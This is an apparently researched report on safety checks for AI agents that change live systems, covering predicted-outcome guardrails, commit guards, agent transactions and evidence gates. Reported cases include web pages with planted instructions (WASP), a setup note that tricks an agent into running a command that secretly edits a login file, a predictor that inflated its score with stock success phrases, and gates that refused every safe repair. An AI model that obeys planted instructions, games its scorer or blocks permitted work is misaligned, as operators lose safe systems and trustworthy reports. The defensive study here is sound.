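Exact matching is too strict for the open-ended tasks, where different wordings can describe the same result. Even so, the table suggests that a small model can learn a narrow, regular system very well from enough recordings. Accuracy in the three most regular environments levelled off at about 20,000 recorded runs. A company is unlikely to have that many recordings of an operation such as removing a database replica.

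*Qwen-AgentWorld* tested newer models on recordings from real environments, partly with automatic checks. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, passing 72.9% of the checks. The best score for any model was 82.9% on outside tools, 81.6% on web pages and 68.6% on terminals. The researchers chose cases that test particular abilities, such as remembering an earlier change or following special instructions for the simulation, so these scores don't measure how often models get ordinary steps wrong. Models released since then may do better.

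One ability tested was predicting failures. The model should predict an error, not a plausible success, if a command would fail because a file is missing. If a plan creates a new replica and then deletes an old one, a preview that wrongly shows the creation succeeding would make the deletion look safe.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* also had a language model score the predictions on five qualities. Format and consistency scored highest and factual correctness lowest, so a predicted page can look right and still contain false information. During training, one model learned to raise its score by adding phrases like "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The researchers countered this with automatic checks and stricter scoring. A team that trains its own predictor could have the same problem.

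Accuracy figures from different studies are hard to compare. In *R-WoM* (2025), models chose the true next screen from two candidates more than 75% of the time, but guessing would give 50%. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports that training raised accuracy on ALFWorld from 16.8% to 76.2%. The researchers measured accuracy with the same score they used for training, which could inflate the result, so they added a blinded human evaluation.

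Other researchers have tried to measure the errors that matter. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) argues that a close textual match doesn't guarantee that an agent would make the same decision in the predicted state. *MemWM* (2026) scores whether a prediction preserves the facts that affect behaviour. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) tests whether a judge can use the prediction to tell the true next page from the page another action would have produced. For a policy check, the best measure would be how often the rule gives the same verdict on the predicted state as on the real one, because one wrong word, such as "healthy", can reverse the verdict.

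### Guardrails that judge predicted outcomes

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks, WASP and OS-Harm, with GPT-4o as the agent. In WASP, web pages contain instructions planted to mislead the agent. OS-Harm also covers the agent's own bad decisions, such as storing a password as plain text. HarmonyGuard, one of the guardrails they compared, judges an action from the current situation without predicting its outcome.

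| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety instructions | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred did best on every measure, but the test provides little evidence about how well it prevents delayed harm, its main purpose. On the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, the agent already followed the rules 93.2% of the time without a guardrail. The percentages are consistent with a total of 44 such tasks, so SafePred's improvement to 100% would amount to three tasks.

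In a separate test, the guardrails labelled individual recorded steps as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and raised false alarms on 4.5% of the safe steps. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a model that judges text against written policies, was right 89.4% of the time and raised false alarms on 2.5%.

SafePred passed unsafe steps as safe in at least 4.9% of all steps, because it mislabelled 9.4% and false alarms account for at most 4.5 points of that. The same calculation gives at least 8.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. SafePred therefore missed fewer harms but raised more false alarms.

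Chen and colleagues found that weaker models used as predictors often treated reasonable exploration as dangerous. With one predictor, the agent completed 19% of the OS-Harm tasks, fewer than it completed with no guardrail.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements: no predictor, a predictor that the agent could choose to consult, and a gate that blocked actions predicted to cause a violation. Four language models were tested, each serving as both agent and predictor.

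In digital workflows, the gate raised all four models' safety scores by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100. The optional predictor raised two scores and lowered two. The gate hardly affected one model's task completion but lowered the others' by 1.2 to 8.4 points. It also used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). In simulated household tasks, the gate increased the share of runs confirmed as both safe and successful for one model and reduced it for the other three.

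The paper's title fairly describes the results as a whole, but the gate made every model safer in the digital workflows, which are closer to infrastructure work.

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven models' predictions separately, on recorded runs. Overall accuracy often hid missed risks because most actions were harmless. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are risky, and a predictor detects 20 of them and raises 10 false alarms. It is correct on 960 actions, an accuracy of 96%, but it misses 60% of the risky ones. A predictor that always answered "safe" would be 95% accurate.

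### Wrong predictions and wrong judgements

A guardrail of this kind can fail in two places, and the final verdict doesn't show which. Suppose B has already failed and the web page shows the failure.

| Prediction after removing C | Verdict | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is healthy | Block | Nothing |
| Only A is healthy | Allow | The judgement |
| A and B are healthy | Allow | The prediction |

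A better predictor wouldn't help in the second-to-last row, nor would a better judge in the last row, where the judgement is already right for the predicted state.

Part of the study by Wang and colleagues tested judgement alone. They gave GPT-4 the true next state and asked for the player's score and whether the game was over or won. Its answers were right 92.1% of the time with the best set of rules and 61.5% of the time without any rules. A team can avoid much of this error by having the language model predict only the state, as structured data, and using an ordinary policy program to judge it.

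To remove errors in the immediate prediction, Zhao and colleagues ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and gave the gate the observed result. With the model Qwen3.5-27B, the safety score was 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 with predicted results. At least in this test, wrong predictions of the next state don't seem to have caused most of the remaining violations. Some may have come from later steps, or from how the agent used the feedback.

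They also reversed the predictor's warnings, so that the gate tended to block safe actions and allow risky ones. The safety score rose to 90.1, but task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. A high safety score therefore doesn't show that the predictions were right, because an agent that gets almost nothing done also breaks few rules.

### Errors over many steps

An agent may preview a whole plan before starting it. If each predicted step is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 steps of a plan are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Wang and colleagues calculate that at GPT-4's best rate of 59.9%, the chance for ten steps is less than 1%.

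Errors may not be independent, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a predictor is always right on nine tasks out of ten but gets only 80% of the steps right on the tenth. Its average accuracy is 98%, and its chance of getting all 20 steps of a task right is about 90% (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8²⁰). However the errors are distributed, a predictor that is right 98% of the time at every step has between a 60% and a 98% chance of getting all 20 right. The lower limit comes from the union bound, since the chance of at least one error is at most 20 × 2%, or 40%.

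Accuracy can also fall as a preview gets longer. Wang and colleagues gave the model the true current state for every prediction, but in a 20-step preview, each prediction after the first starts from the previous predicted state. A mistake at step 3 can therefore make all the later states wrong too.

Many prediction errors don't matter. If the model predicts the wrong colour for a button, the check for the two-replica rule still gives the same result. Li and colleagues let agents complete tasks inside a trained world model, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replays by the agents' normal success rate. In TextWorld the average ratio was 0.92, although the model predicted the exact next state only 70.6% of the time. If every wrong prediction had made a run fail and the errors had been independent, only about 3% of ten-step runs would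 have succeeded. However, the ratio measures completed tasks, and an agent can complete a task while breaking a rule.

WebShop's ratio was only 0.67, mainly because the model couldn't predict the shop's search results. When the researchers supplied real results at the start, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. A guardrail can also use real results by predicting one action at a time and reading the real page after each. This doesn't help if the first wrong prediction is about an irreversible action.

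The model also did worse when agents behaved in unfamiliar ways. After training only on GPT-4o's runs in SciWorld, its ratio for the weaker GPT-4o-mini was 0.49. Training on runs from four agents raised this to 0.81. Dangerous infrastructure states, such as a database with one failed replica and another being rebuilt, are probably rare in training data too. A predictor's average accuracy may therefore overstate its accuracy when a mistake would do the most damage.

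### A warning or a permission?

Learned previews can cover systems that have no planning tool, and asking for a prediction doesn't change the live system. They can also catch mistakes before an irreversible step. Li and colleagues had a world model predict the result of each WebShop purchase, and the agent bought the item only if the model predicted success. With up to two such checks, all seven agents completed more tasks. GPT-5's completion rate rose from 51.0% to 53.3%, and GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 17.7% to 33.3%.

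More checks didn't always help. With up to 50 checks, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate was 25.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checking changes the agent's context and behaviour. Another possible reason is that each extra attempt gives a bad purchase another chance to pass by mistake.

As a rough calculation, suppose 100 of 10,000 proposed actions would break a rule, and a predictor detects 60 of them. Suppose it also raises false alarms on 4.5% of the 9,900 harmless actions, the rate that Chen and colleagues measured for SafePred. It would prevent 60 violations and let 40 through, but it would also block about 446 harmless actions, so only about 12% of its warnings would be correct. That may be acceptable if a false alarm takes a minute of someone's time and a violation destroys a database.

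A predicted preview helps less if people or agents become less careful after it passes the checks. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, the agent treated a prediction of zero risk as confirmation and published its material without checking further.

For replica C, a predicted violation is a good reason to stop and investigate. If the model predicts no violation, the company should still query the database to confirm that replicas A and B are healthy, because the model's only evidence about them is the text in its prompt.

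## How can the check be tied to the state the action changes?

Querying the database just before removing C still leaves a gap, because B can fail between the answer and the removal. A commit guard closes this gap by making the condition part of the change. The target system tests the condition as it applies the change, and does nothing if the condition is false. A guarded removal of replica C could work like this:

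1. The agent's software reads the replicas' records and stores what it read, including each record's version number.
2. The agent reasons, a tool computes the preview, the policy program checks it, and an engineer approves it. This can take hours, and nobody holds a lock meanwhile.
3. The software sends the removal together with a condition, such as "B's record is still at version 4" or "A and B are both healthy".
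4. The target tests the condition and applies the change in one indivisible step, so no other change can come between them.
5. If the condition is false, the target changes nothing and reports a refusal. The agent has to read the records again and reconsider.

Databases have long tied checks to the state they depend on. *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (Kung and Robinson, 1981) describes how a transaction can read and compute without locks if the database checks, before committing, that nothing the transaction read has changed. The method is called optimistic because it assumes that conflicts will be rare. When one occurs, the database repeats the transaction.

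The policy check tests r, the recorded state, while a commit guard tests s, the actual state at commit. A version check confirms that the relevant records haven't changed since the agent read them. This supports the agreement premise, but it can't correct a record that was already wrong.

A guard can also test a condition g on s directly. The condition is strict enough if g(s) implies I(E(s, a)), so that whenever it's true, the result satisfies the rule. The least strict such condition is I(E(s, a)) itself, called the weakest precondition. For removing C, this condition is "At least two healthy replicas other than C are in different zones." If B had failed but a new healthy replica, D, had started in zone 3, this condition would allow the removal, while a version check on B would refuse it. Both guards still rely on the prediction that removing C doesn't affect the other replicas.

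### What Terraform's stale-plan error detects

Terraform will not apply a saved plan if the state file has changed since the plan was made, and reports "Saved plan is stale". A reply to kansberry in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains how Terraform checks this. Every version of the state file has a lineage, an identifier that stays the same for the life of the file, and a serial, a number that rises with each new version. The saved plan contains copies of both, and Terraform applies the plan only if they match those in the latest state file. A different serial produces the stale-plan error, and a different lineage produces a separate one.

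The error message, as a user quotes it in *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, includes the words "the state was changed by another operation", where "the state" means the state file. The test compares two records and doesn't check the cloud, so it can't detect changes made outside Terraform. If B's disk fails at 2:40, or an engineer deletes B by hand, the serial stays the same and Terraform still accepts the plan from 2:00. According to HashiCorp, Terraform's next run creates a plan to restore the configured settings.

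The error can also appear when nothing relevant has changed. *Showing what has changed on stale plan* says that commands that edit only the record, such as `terraform import`, can cause it. A run that changes an unrelated server in the same state file would also cause it. kansberry saw the error even when the serial and lineage both seemed unchanged, and the thread doesn't establish why.

The guard does protect against other Terraform runs. Suppose two agents using the same state file each save a plan at 2:00, one to remove B and one to remove C. The first removal raises the serial, so Terraform refuses the second plan, even though the plans remove different replicas. A plan that fails halfway can also become stale, which stops anyone from reapplying it to a half-changed system.

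A team can look for outside changes by making a new plan immediately before applying and comparing it with the approved one. The reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan* suggests printing both as text and comparing the lines. A new plan would show that somebody had deleted B, but perhaps not that B's disk was failing. Something could also still change in the short time between the new plan and the removal.

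### Version tokens, conditions and locks

Many services already accept guarded requests. On the web, a server can give each version of an object a tag. A client sends the tag back in the `If-Match` field, and the server makes the change only if the tag is still current. Kubernetes objects have a similar token, `resourceVersion`. DynamoDB accepts a condition, or predicate, on a record's contents and tests it as part of the write.

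A database can also run the check and the write as one transaction. The program can lock the records, read them again, test the rule and write, while other programs wait. Or it can use serializable transactions, which can run at the same time. The database cancels one if their combined result couldn't have come from running them one after another. Either way, the transaction can start after the agent has finished reasoning and then last a fraction of a second, unlike the locks that agents held while reasoning in the CoAgent experiments.

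The next table shows how four guards would respond if something changed before the removal of C.

| Change before the removal | Right response | Saved Terraform plan | Version of C only | Versions of A, B and C | Condition: A and B healthy, in different zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Terraform run resizes an unrelated server | Allow | Refuses | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Somebody edits A's maintenance window in the cloud | Allow | Allows | Allows | Refuses | Allows |
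| B fails, and its health record changes | Refuse | Allows | Allows | Refuses | Refuses |
| Another team creates a backup job that reads from C | Refuse | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |

Checking only C's version misses B's failure, because C's record hasn't changed. None of the guards detects the backup job, because it doesn't appear in any of the records they test.

### Comparing guards on the same changes

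Zheng and colleagues built a test suite called ShiftGuard to measure how often guards block harmless changes and let through harmful ones. It covers sixteen operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone a role. The main test, described earlier, used a PostgreSQL database and made competing changes just before the write. It ran 3,520 scripted attempts against each guard, and the proposed action always suited the data the agent had seen.

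| Guard | Harmless changes blocked | Unsafe writes, of all attempts | Attempts completed safely | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 0.22 ms |
| Global counter that rises with most changes | 100% | 0% | 29.0% | 0.13 ms |
| Version of the record | 80% | 0% | 38.1% | 0.10 ms |
| Condition on the record | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.19 ms |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.68 ms |
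| Lock, check and write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% | 0.52 ms |

The version check blocked 80% of harmless changes because of how the test was designed. Of the 1,600 harmless changes, 1,280 altered the record itself and 320 altered only separate monitoring data. The check blocked all the changes to the record and none of the others. It would block far fewer in a system where most harmless changes affect other records.

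In the earlier test with randomly timed changes, when 70% of the changes were harmless, agents safely completed 77.8% of attempts using a condition, 33.5% using a version check and 3.5% using the global counter. The counter probably did so badly because unrelated writes that set up other attempts could also raise it.

The lock's high completion rate needs careful interpretation. The lock made a competing program wait until the agent had finished, so the agent's check was still true when the agent wrote, but the harmful change still happened afterwards. If an administrator withdraws an agent's permission while the agent holds the lock, the action still goes through before the withdrawal takes effect. A lock also can't delay a disk failure.

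All the guards took less than a millisecond, which is negligible compared with the seconds a language model takes for one step. However, Zheng and colleagues ran the database on a local machine, and a guarded request to a distant cloud service would take longer.

### Conditions that nobody listed

The condition's perfect score applies only to hazards it covered. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the declared conditions didn't mention and ran each 20 times. The condition let all five through every time.

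In three of the five cases, the record itself changed because an approval expired, someone promoted a newer data snapshot, or another replacement of the same login credential began. The version check and the global counter blocked these. In the other two, a new reference to a file appeared in a separate table, or a worker quota ran out. These got past all three guards because neither the record's version nor the counter had changed.

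A condition checks only what its author listed, so it allows both harmless changes and harmful ones that the author didn't foresee. A version check doesn't need a list, so it also detects unexpected changes to the record, but it raises more false alarms. These may be acceptable for a rare and irreversible action, such as deleting a replica, but they could stop most of the work of an agent that updates busy records all day.

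Mistakes in the condition can also make the guard fail. When the researchers removed the clause about permissions, the guard allowed every write made after a permission was withdrawn. Reading permissions from an outdated copy had the same effect. When a separate service checked permissions before the database write, the guard missed every withdrawal between the two steps, and 9.1% of all attempts in that test were unsafe.

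### When the condition concerns other records

Whether C may be removed depends on A and B, so a condition on C's own record isn't enough. Zheng and colleagues studied a similar case, in which an agent may delete a file only if no other record refers to it. They tried three versions of the guard, running each 100 times in every situation.

| Guard on the deletion | Reference already saved | Another program is still saving a reference |
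|---|---|---|
| Condition on the file's record | 100% unsafe | 100% unsafe |
| The same, plus a search for references | 0% unsafe | 100% unsafe |
| Lock the file's record, then search for references | 0% unsafe | 0% unsafe |

The search alone failed because the database ran it on the data as it stood when the deletion command began. The other program had written its reference but hadn't committed it, so the search didn't find it.

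In the version that worked, both programs had to lock the file's record first. The deletion waited until the other program had committed, then searched in a new command and found the reference. The lock raised the median deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds when no other program was involved.

A shared lock on the company's replica set also requires every program that removes a replica or changes a health mark to take the lock first. An engineer who removes B through the cloud provider's web page would bypass it.

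### Version numbers copied by a language model

A version check also depends on where the version number comes from. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues used 3,456 proposals from three small language models. Each proposal included an expected version number for the record, generated by the model. When the guard relied on this number, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, but none did when it used a number that the surrounding software had stored at the time of reading.

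Suppose the model reads a record at version 17 but writes 18 in its proposal. A competing change then invalidates the action and raises the record to version 18. The numbers now match by accident, so the write goes through.

In the main set of proposals, all the unsafe writes came from one model, Phi-4-mini. In 43.7% of its proposals, it wrote a different number from the one shown, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. The other two models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma4-8B, had none, so the 4.9% is an average over very different models. In additional tests, the unsafe-write rate was 14.8% for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.1% for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.1% for Gemma4-31B. Llama's rate rose to 31.7% when the researchers collected its proposals again. The researchers ran compressed versions of the models on their own machines with extended reasoning switched off, and today's strongest models may rarely miscopy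 a number. But software can store the number exactly, so there's little reason to let a model handle it.

The models' stated confidence predicted whether an action was safe about as well as chance, so it could not replace a guard. This makes sense because the models had no information about what had changed after they read the data.

### What the agent does after a refusal

A refusal prevents one write, but the agent may try again. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different notices after a harmful change, when no retry would have been safe.

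| Content of the notice | Agent tried the same action again |
|---|---|
| The version changed, plus data from a copy that may be out of date | 48.2% |
| The version changed, plus the current data | 26.6% |
| A condition failed, plus the current data | 5.2% |
| The condition that failed and the value found | 1.6% |

Retries are especially risky with a version check. If an agent reads the new version number and repeats its request, the request will pass because the record hasn't changed since the second reading. The check only shows that the agent received the latest data. Retrying can't make a condition such as "B is healthy" true. After a refusal, the team should require a new preview and a new policy check, and the refusal notice should name the condition that failed.

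The researchers chose ShiftGuard's mix of harmful and harmless changes, so none of the percentages shows how often a guard would block useful work in a real company. They also developed the guards and the scoring program for the same sixteen operations, so both could miss the same problems.

### A refund that stays valid when its limit falls

A system can combine the two approaches by rechecking an action when the version changes instead of refusing it outright. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ATR that does this.

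In the paper's main example, an agent proposes an £80 refund for a defective order and waits for approval. The refund depends on five conditions: the order was delivered, it has a defect, nobody has refunded it yet, £80 doesn't exceed the current refund limit, and the agent has authority to issue refunds. The limit is £100 when the agent reads it.

| Change while the refund waits | Condition affected | ATR's response |
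|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | None | Update the name and continue |
| The limit falls from £100 to £90 | 80 ≤ 90 is true | Continue |
| Somebody corrects the record to show no defect | The defect condition is false | Return the task to the agent |
| The limit falls from £100 to £50 | 80 ≤ 50 is false | Block |
| Another worker issues the refund | The refund is no longer outstanding | Block |

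Each of these changes gives some record a new version, so an ordinary version check would stop the refund in all five cases, even though the refund is still justified in two of them.

ATR stores the facts the agent read, the conditions that must remain true and the links between them. When a fact changes, ATR follows the links and tests only the affected conditions. It tests again immediately before the refund, because a change notification can arrive late or not at all. It then sends the refund request with the version tokens of the facts it just tested, and the target system carries out the refund only if those tokens still match.

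Each condition must be a small program that ATR can run. A model's written explanation of its decision can't serve as a condition, because ATR can't reliably test free text against new data. Someone therefore has to write the conditions or check those that a model proposes.

### Five assumptions behind ATR's guarantee

Lyu, Ren and colleagues give a safety proposition with five assumptions.

| Assumption | Meaning | How it could fail for the refund |
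|---|---|---|
| Dependency completeness | ATR has a link from every fact that could affect the action | Nobody linked the refund to the limit |
| Sound conditions | Each condition's program gives the right answer | The program compares pounds with euros |
| Faithful tokens | Any change that could affect a condition also changes the fact's token | An administrator lowers the limit without changing its version |
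| Matching observation | The token sent to the target belongs to the value that ATR tested | ATR tests the limit of £100 but sends the token for £50 |
| Atomic enforcement | The target applies the action only while every required token matches | The payment service checks the order's token but ignores the limit's |

If all five hold, and the tokens sent to the target cover the facts behind an action's critical condition, the action can't commit through ATR while that condition is false. The argument has two cases.

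- Suppose the condition becomes false before ATR's last test. ATR has a link from the changed fact to the action, so it runs the condition's program. The program gives the right answer, and ATR blocks the action.
- Suppose the condition becomes false after that test. The change gives the fact a new token, which no longer matches the one ATR sent. The target therefore refuses the action.

The words "through ATR" exclude an agent that can reach the payment service by another route. The proposition also doesn't cover conditions that nobody wrote down.

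The assumption about tokens is hardest to satisfy for replica C, because B's disk can fail before any record of B's health changes. If a monitoring program tests B every 30 seconds, a guard could approve the removal using a health mark up to 30 seconds old. At the earlier rate of one failure a year, the chance of a failure in a 30-second period is about 0.0001%, compared with 0.011% for an hour's wait. A guard can greatly reduce this risk but can't remove it, because it checks only a record of the disk's health.

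The target also has to support the check. A cloud provider may offer no way to request "Delete C only if B is healthy." The team could then put a small program in front of the provider to take the shared lock, read B's health and immediately delete C. There might still be a gap of about a second between the read and the deletion.

### What ATR's 210,000 runs tested

Lyu, Ren and colleagues report that ATR made no mistakes in 210,000 runs, but those runs repeat only 15 cases, 14,000 times each. The researchers wrote three scenarios (a refund, the repair of a cloud service and a purchase) and tested five changes in each. The tests used no language model, and the expected answers came from the same rules that defined the cases. The runs show that the program follows its rules reliably, and the repetitions mainly help to measure its speed.

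Of the 210,000 proposed actions, 84,000 were still justified after the change and 126,000 weren't. Without a check, the system released all 126,000 unjustified actions. A version check released none of them but sent all 84,000 justified actions back for replanning. ATR handled both groups correctly. The version check stopped every harmless case in this test, compared with 80% in ShiftGuard, because every harmless change here altered a version the agent had read.

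ATR's guarantee depends on the action being linked to every critical fact. In other tests, the researchers randomly deleted the only link to a critical fact in 1%, 5% and 10% of unsafe cases. ATR then wrongly allowed 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of the unsafe cases, so every missing link led to an error. A team that isn't sure which facts matter can link an action to everything the agent read, which causes extra checks but no missed ones. Linking everything doesn't help if the condition itself is missing.

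In another test, a refund policy changed after ATR's check but before the refund. The target carried out the invalid refund in all 100 runs when it compared only the order's token, and refused it in all 100 when it also compared the policy's token. The runs repeated one scheduled sequence, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it would matter.

ATR's selective testing saves little testing time. With 4,093 recorded facts, it took about 9 microseconds, while retesting everything took about 2.6 milliseconds, and both are tiny compared with a model's response time. The greater benefit is that the agent doesn't have to repeat its reasoning or wait for another approval after every harmless change.

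### Holding back effects until commit

The guards so far protect a single action, but an agent's task often has many steps, and a problem may be visible only when those steps are viewed together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating an outage that reads logs containing a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to the team. Each step is reasonable, but the message may reveal the key.

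Cordon treats the whole task as one transaction.

1. The agent works on a private copy of its files, which the researchers call shadow state. It can read its own changes, but nobody else can.
2. Messages, network requests and other outside actions go into an outbox instead of being sent.
3. Cordon records which results came from which earlier ones, so it can trace the message back to the logs.
4. At the end, it tests the file changes, the waiting actions and the links between them against the rules.
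5. If the task passes, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and releases the outbox. If not, it discards both.

For files, this means the check can observe what a command changes instead of predicting it. In one test, a setup note contained an instruction for the agent to run a helper command. The request looked routine, but the command secretly added data to a file that controls remote logins. A policy program that read only the request would have missed that change. Cordon ran the command on the private copy, found the changed file and blocked the commit.

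The researchers tested 45 tasks, each of which led to a violation that took effect when there was no protection. Simplified versions of existing defences, such as command rules and output filters, stopped 14 of the violations, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The team built the tasks by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk that a transaction can reveal, so the comparison favours Cordon and is weak evidence of how it would perform in ordinary work.

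All 45 tasks contained a violation, so they also couldn't show how often Cordon blocks harmless work. On subsets of two standard benchmarks without planted risks, agents completed about as many tasks with Cordon as without it. Having a person approve every risky step lengthened the average task in the main test from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds.

Cordon also restored files after a failed step well enough for the agent to continue correctly in all 15 trials. With the reset and clean-up commands of Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code, the agent could continue correctly in 12. Git didn't restore some file permissions.

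### Agentic transactions

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents in general. Databases traditionally guarantee atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability, known together as ACID. The paper redefines these four properties for agents.

- **Atomicity:** the effects of a unit of work become visible only if all its required steps and checks succeed. Otherwise the system undoes them or compensates for them.
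- **Consistency:** the agent's reasoning may differ from run to run, but the result must satisfy the task's conditions and fit the evidence.
- **Isolation:** agents that work at the same time must not spoil each other's results, including through shared notes and memory.
- **Durability:** committed results, and the evidence for them, survive a crash and don't depend on what remains in the model's context.

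The researchers tested these ideas with a data-analysis agent that works in small units, checks each one and removes failed attempts from both its files and its memory. On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, the agent scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code using the same language model. On one group of tasks, the agent's score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed attempts could remain in its files and memory.

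This suggests that failed steps can mislead an agent if they stay in its context. But the test measured correct answers, not safe changes to a live system. The agent also based its choice of whether to commit partly on a small model's confidence in the decisions and code, which is much weaker evidence than a condition that a database tests.

### Why messages and outside systems are harder

Cordon can try a file change on a private copy, but it can't try removing a real replica or sending an email. These actions stay in the outbox as descriptions, so any check of their results still relies on a prediction. Holding them back can also stop the agent's work. For example, if the next step needs a new server's address, the agent can't continue until the cloud provider has created the server.

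Waiting in the outbox can also lengthen the check-use gap, so the removal of C needs its own commit guard when Cordon releases it.

Once an action has left the outbox, Cordon can no longer undo it. The usual remedy is compensation, a second action that makes up for the first. The company can create a new replica after removing the wrong one, but it may be without a second copy for hours. It can send a correction after a mistaken email, but the recipients have already read the original.

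If Cordon crashes after sending a request but before recording the reply, it can't determine whether the action happened. Sending the request again might make the same payment twice. Cordon therefore gives each action an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. If the service doesn't support these keys, Cordon marks the action for investigation instead of repeating it.

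When a task changes several outside systems, no single commit covers them all. Suppose a task has to remove C and announce the removal in the team's chat. If it sends the message first and the database host then rejects the removal, the announcement is false. If it removes C first and the chat service is down, the team doesn't get the message. To ensure that both steps happen or neither does, each service would have to prepare its step, guarantee that it will complete the step if told to, and wait for a joint decision. A chat service is unlikely to support this. The team can still choose the less harmful order, which here is to remove C first and send the message only after the host confirms the removal.

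## What protects the rule when the prediction is still wrong?

Suppose the company guards the removal of replica C with the condition "A and B are both healthy". B's server is running, but B stopped receiving updates an hour ago. The monitoring program tests only whether the server answers, so the record still marks B as healthy. The preview and the guard both pass, the company removes C, and A then holds the only current copy of the data.

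A guard can't correct a wrong record, so the company also needs protections that work when its description of the system contains errors.

### Acting only if every plausible state is safe

Evidence usually fits more than one state of the system. A health mark that reads "healthy" fits at least three.

| Possible state of B | Is it safe to remove C? |
|---|---|
| B works normally | Yes |
| B's server runs, but replication has stopped | No |
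| B is gone and the mark is out of date | No |

A cautious gate allows the removal only if it is safe in every state consistent with the evidence. In the earlier notation, if W is the set of those states, I(E(s, a)) must hold for every s in W. This applies the outcome-set idea to the starting state. The hard part is deciding when the evidence is good enough to drop a state from W.

*Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a gate of this kind for AI agents that repair infrastructure. In its main example, a database has three copies, only one of which, the primary, accepts writes, and the primary stops answering. If it has crashed, promoting another copy restores service. But the primary may still be running, cut off by a network fault, and promoting another copy would then create two primaries that accept conflicting writes.

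The gate works as follows.

1. Operators list the possible fault states in advance, along with the actions that are safe in each state and the observations that contradict it.
2. Monitoring programs send signed observations. Operators assign each source to a failure domain, a group of sources that one fault could affect together.
3. An agent proposes an action and submits evidence for it.
4. The gate drops a state only if at least f + 1 separate failure domains contradict it. Here f is the number of faulty domains the operators want to tolerate.
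5. The gate allows the action if it is safe in every remaining state and f + 1 separate domains confirm the reason for it.
6. Otherwise, the gate runs a read-only test that can tell the remaining states apart, or it calls a person.

In the example, f is 2. A failed database connection is evidence from only one domain, so both fault states, a crash and a network fault, remain on the list, and no repair is safe in both. The gate then queries the server's management interface and a separate store that records which copy is primary. If all three sources indicate a crash, the gate drops the network fault from the list and allows the promotion.

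If the operators' rules are right, any evidence that contradicts the true state must include a false observation. To drop the true state, the gate would need such evidence from f + 1 separate domains, so at least f + 1 domains would have to be faulty. If at most f are faulty, the true state stays on the list, and an action that is safe in every listed state is safe in the true one.

Five agents that all cite the same failed connection provide evidence from only one domain, so the number of agents doesn't matter. The gate also has to look for an action that is safe in every remaining state. Checking the states in pairs isn't enough. Suppose actions 1 and 2 are safe in the first state, 2 and 3 in the second, and 1 and 3 in the third. Every pair of states shares a safe action, but no action is safe in all three.

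Suppose the company wants to tolerate one faulty source when it removes replica C. The cloud provider's server list and a query on A both contradict the possibility that B is gone. Only the query on A contradicts the possibility that replication has stopped, so the gate refuses the removal. The gate could then read a recent order directly from B to get the second piece of evidence it needs.

### What the gate assumes, and what it refuses

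The guarantee fails if the operators overlooked the real fault, wrote a wrong rule or put sources that share a weakness into separate domains. It also fails if too many sources are faulty or the system changes in a way the gate doesn't detect. Suppose each of three sources is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together one time in a million. If a shared fault also misled all three one time in 10,000, they would be wrong together about a hundred times as often.

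He and Yu wrote 36 test incidents, 31 of which met the assumptions. In 9 of those, a repair was safe and justified. In 17, the right response was to wait. In the other 5, the proposed action wouldn't have broken a safety rule, but the reason for it was false. The table shows results with scripted agents.

| Arrangement | Justified repairs made (of 9) | Safety rule broken (of 31) | Unjustified actions (of 5) |
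|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no gate | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Majority vote of five agents, no gate | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Gate without extra tests | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Gate with extra tests | 9 | 0 | 1 |

An earlier version of the gate broke a rule in one case because the system changed during a test. The researchers fixed this after seeing the result, so the zero in the last row isn't a new finding. A new set of 12 cases also produced no unsafe actions. The remaining unjustified action relied on a condition that stopped being true before the commit, and the gate blocked it once the researchers required the target to recheck such conditions.

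The other 5 of the 36 incidents each broke one assumption, and the gate allowed an unsafe action in all 5. This matches the theory's prediction, but it means the gate gives no warning when an assumption fails.

Caution can lead a system to refuse safe work. In a 40-case pilot, an early version allowed no unsafe actions, but it also allowed none of the 19 safe repairs. It had discarded 95 valid pieces of reasoning because the agents that supplied them had voted to wait or investigate.

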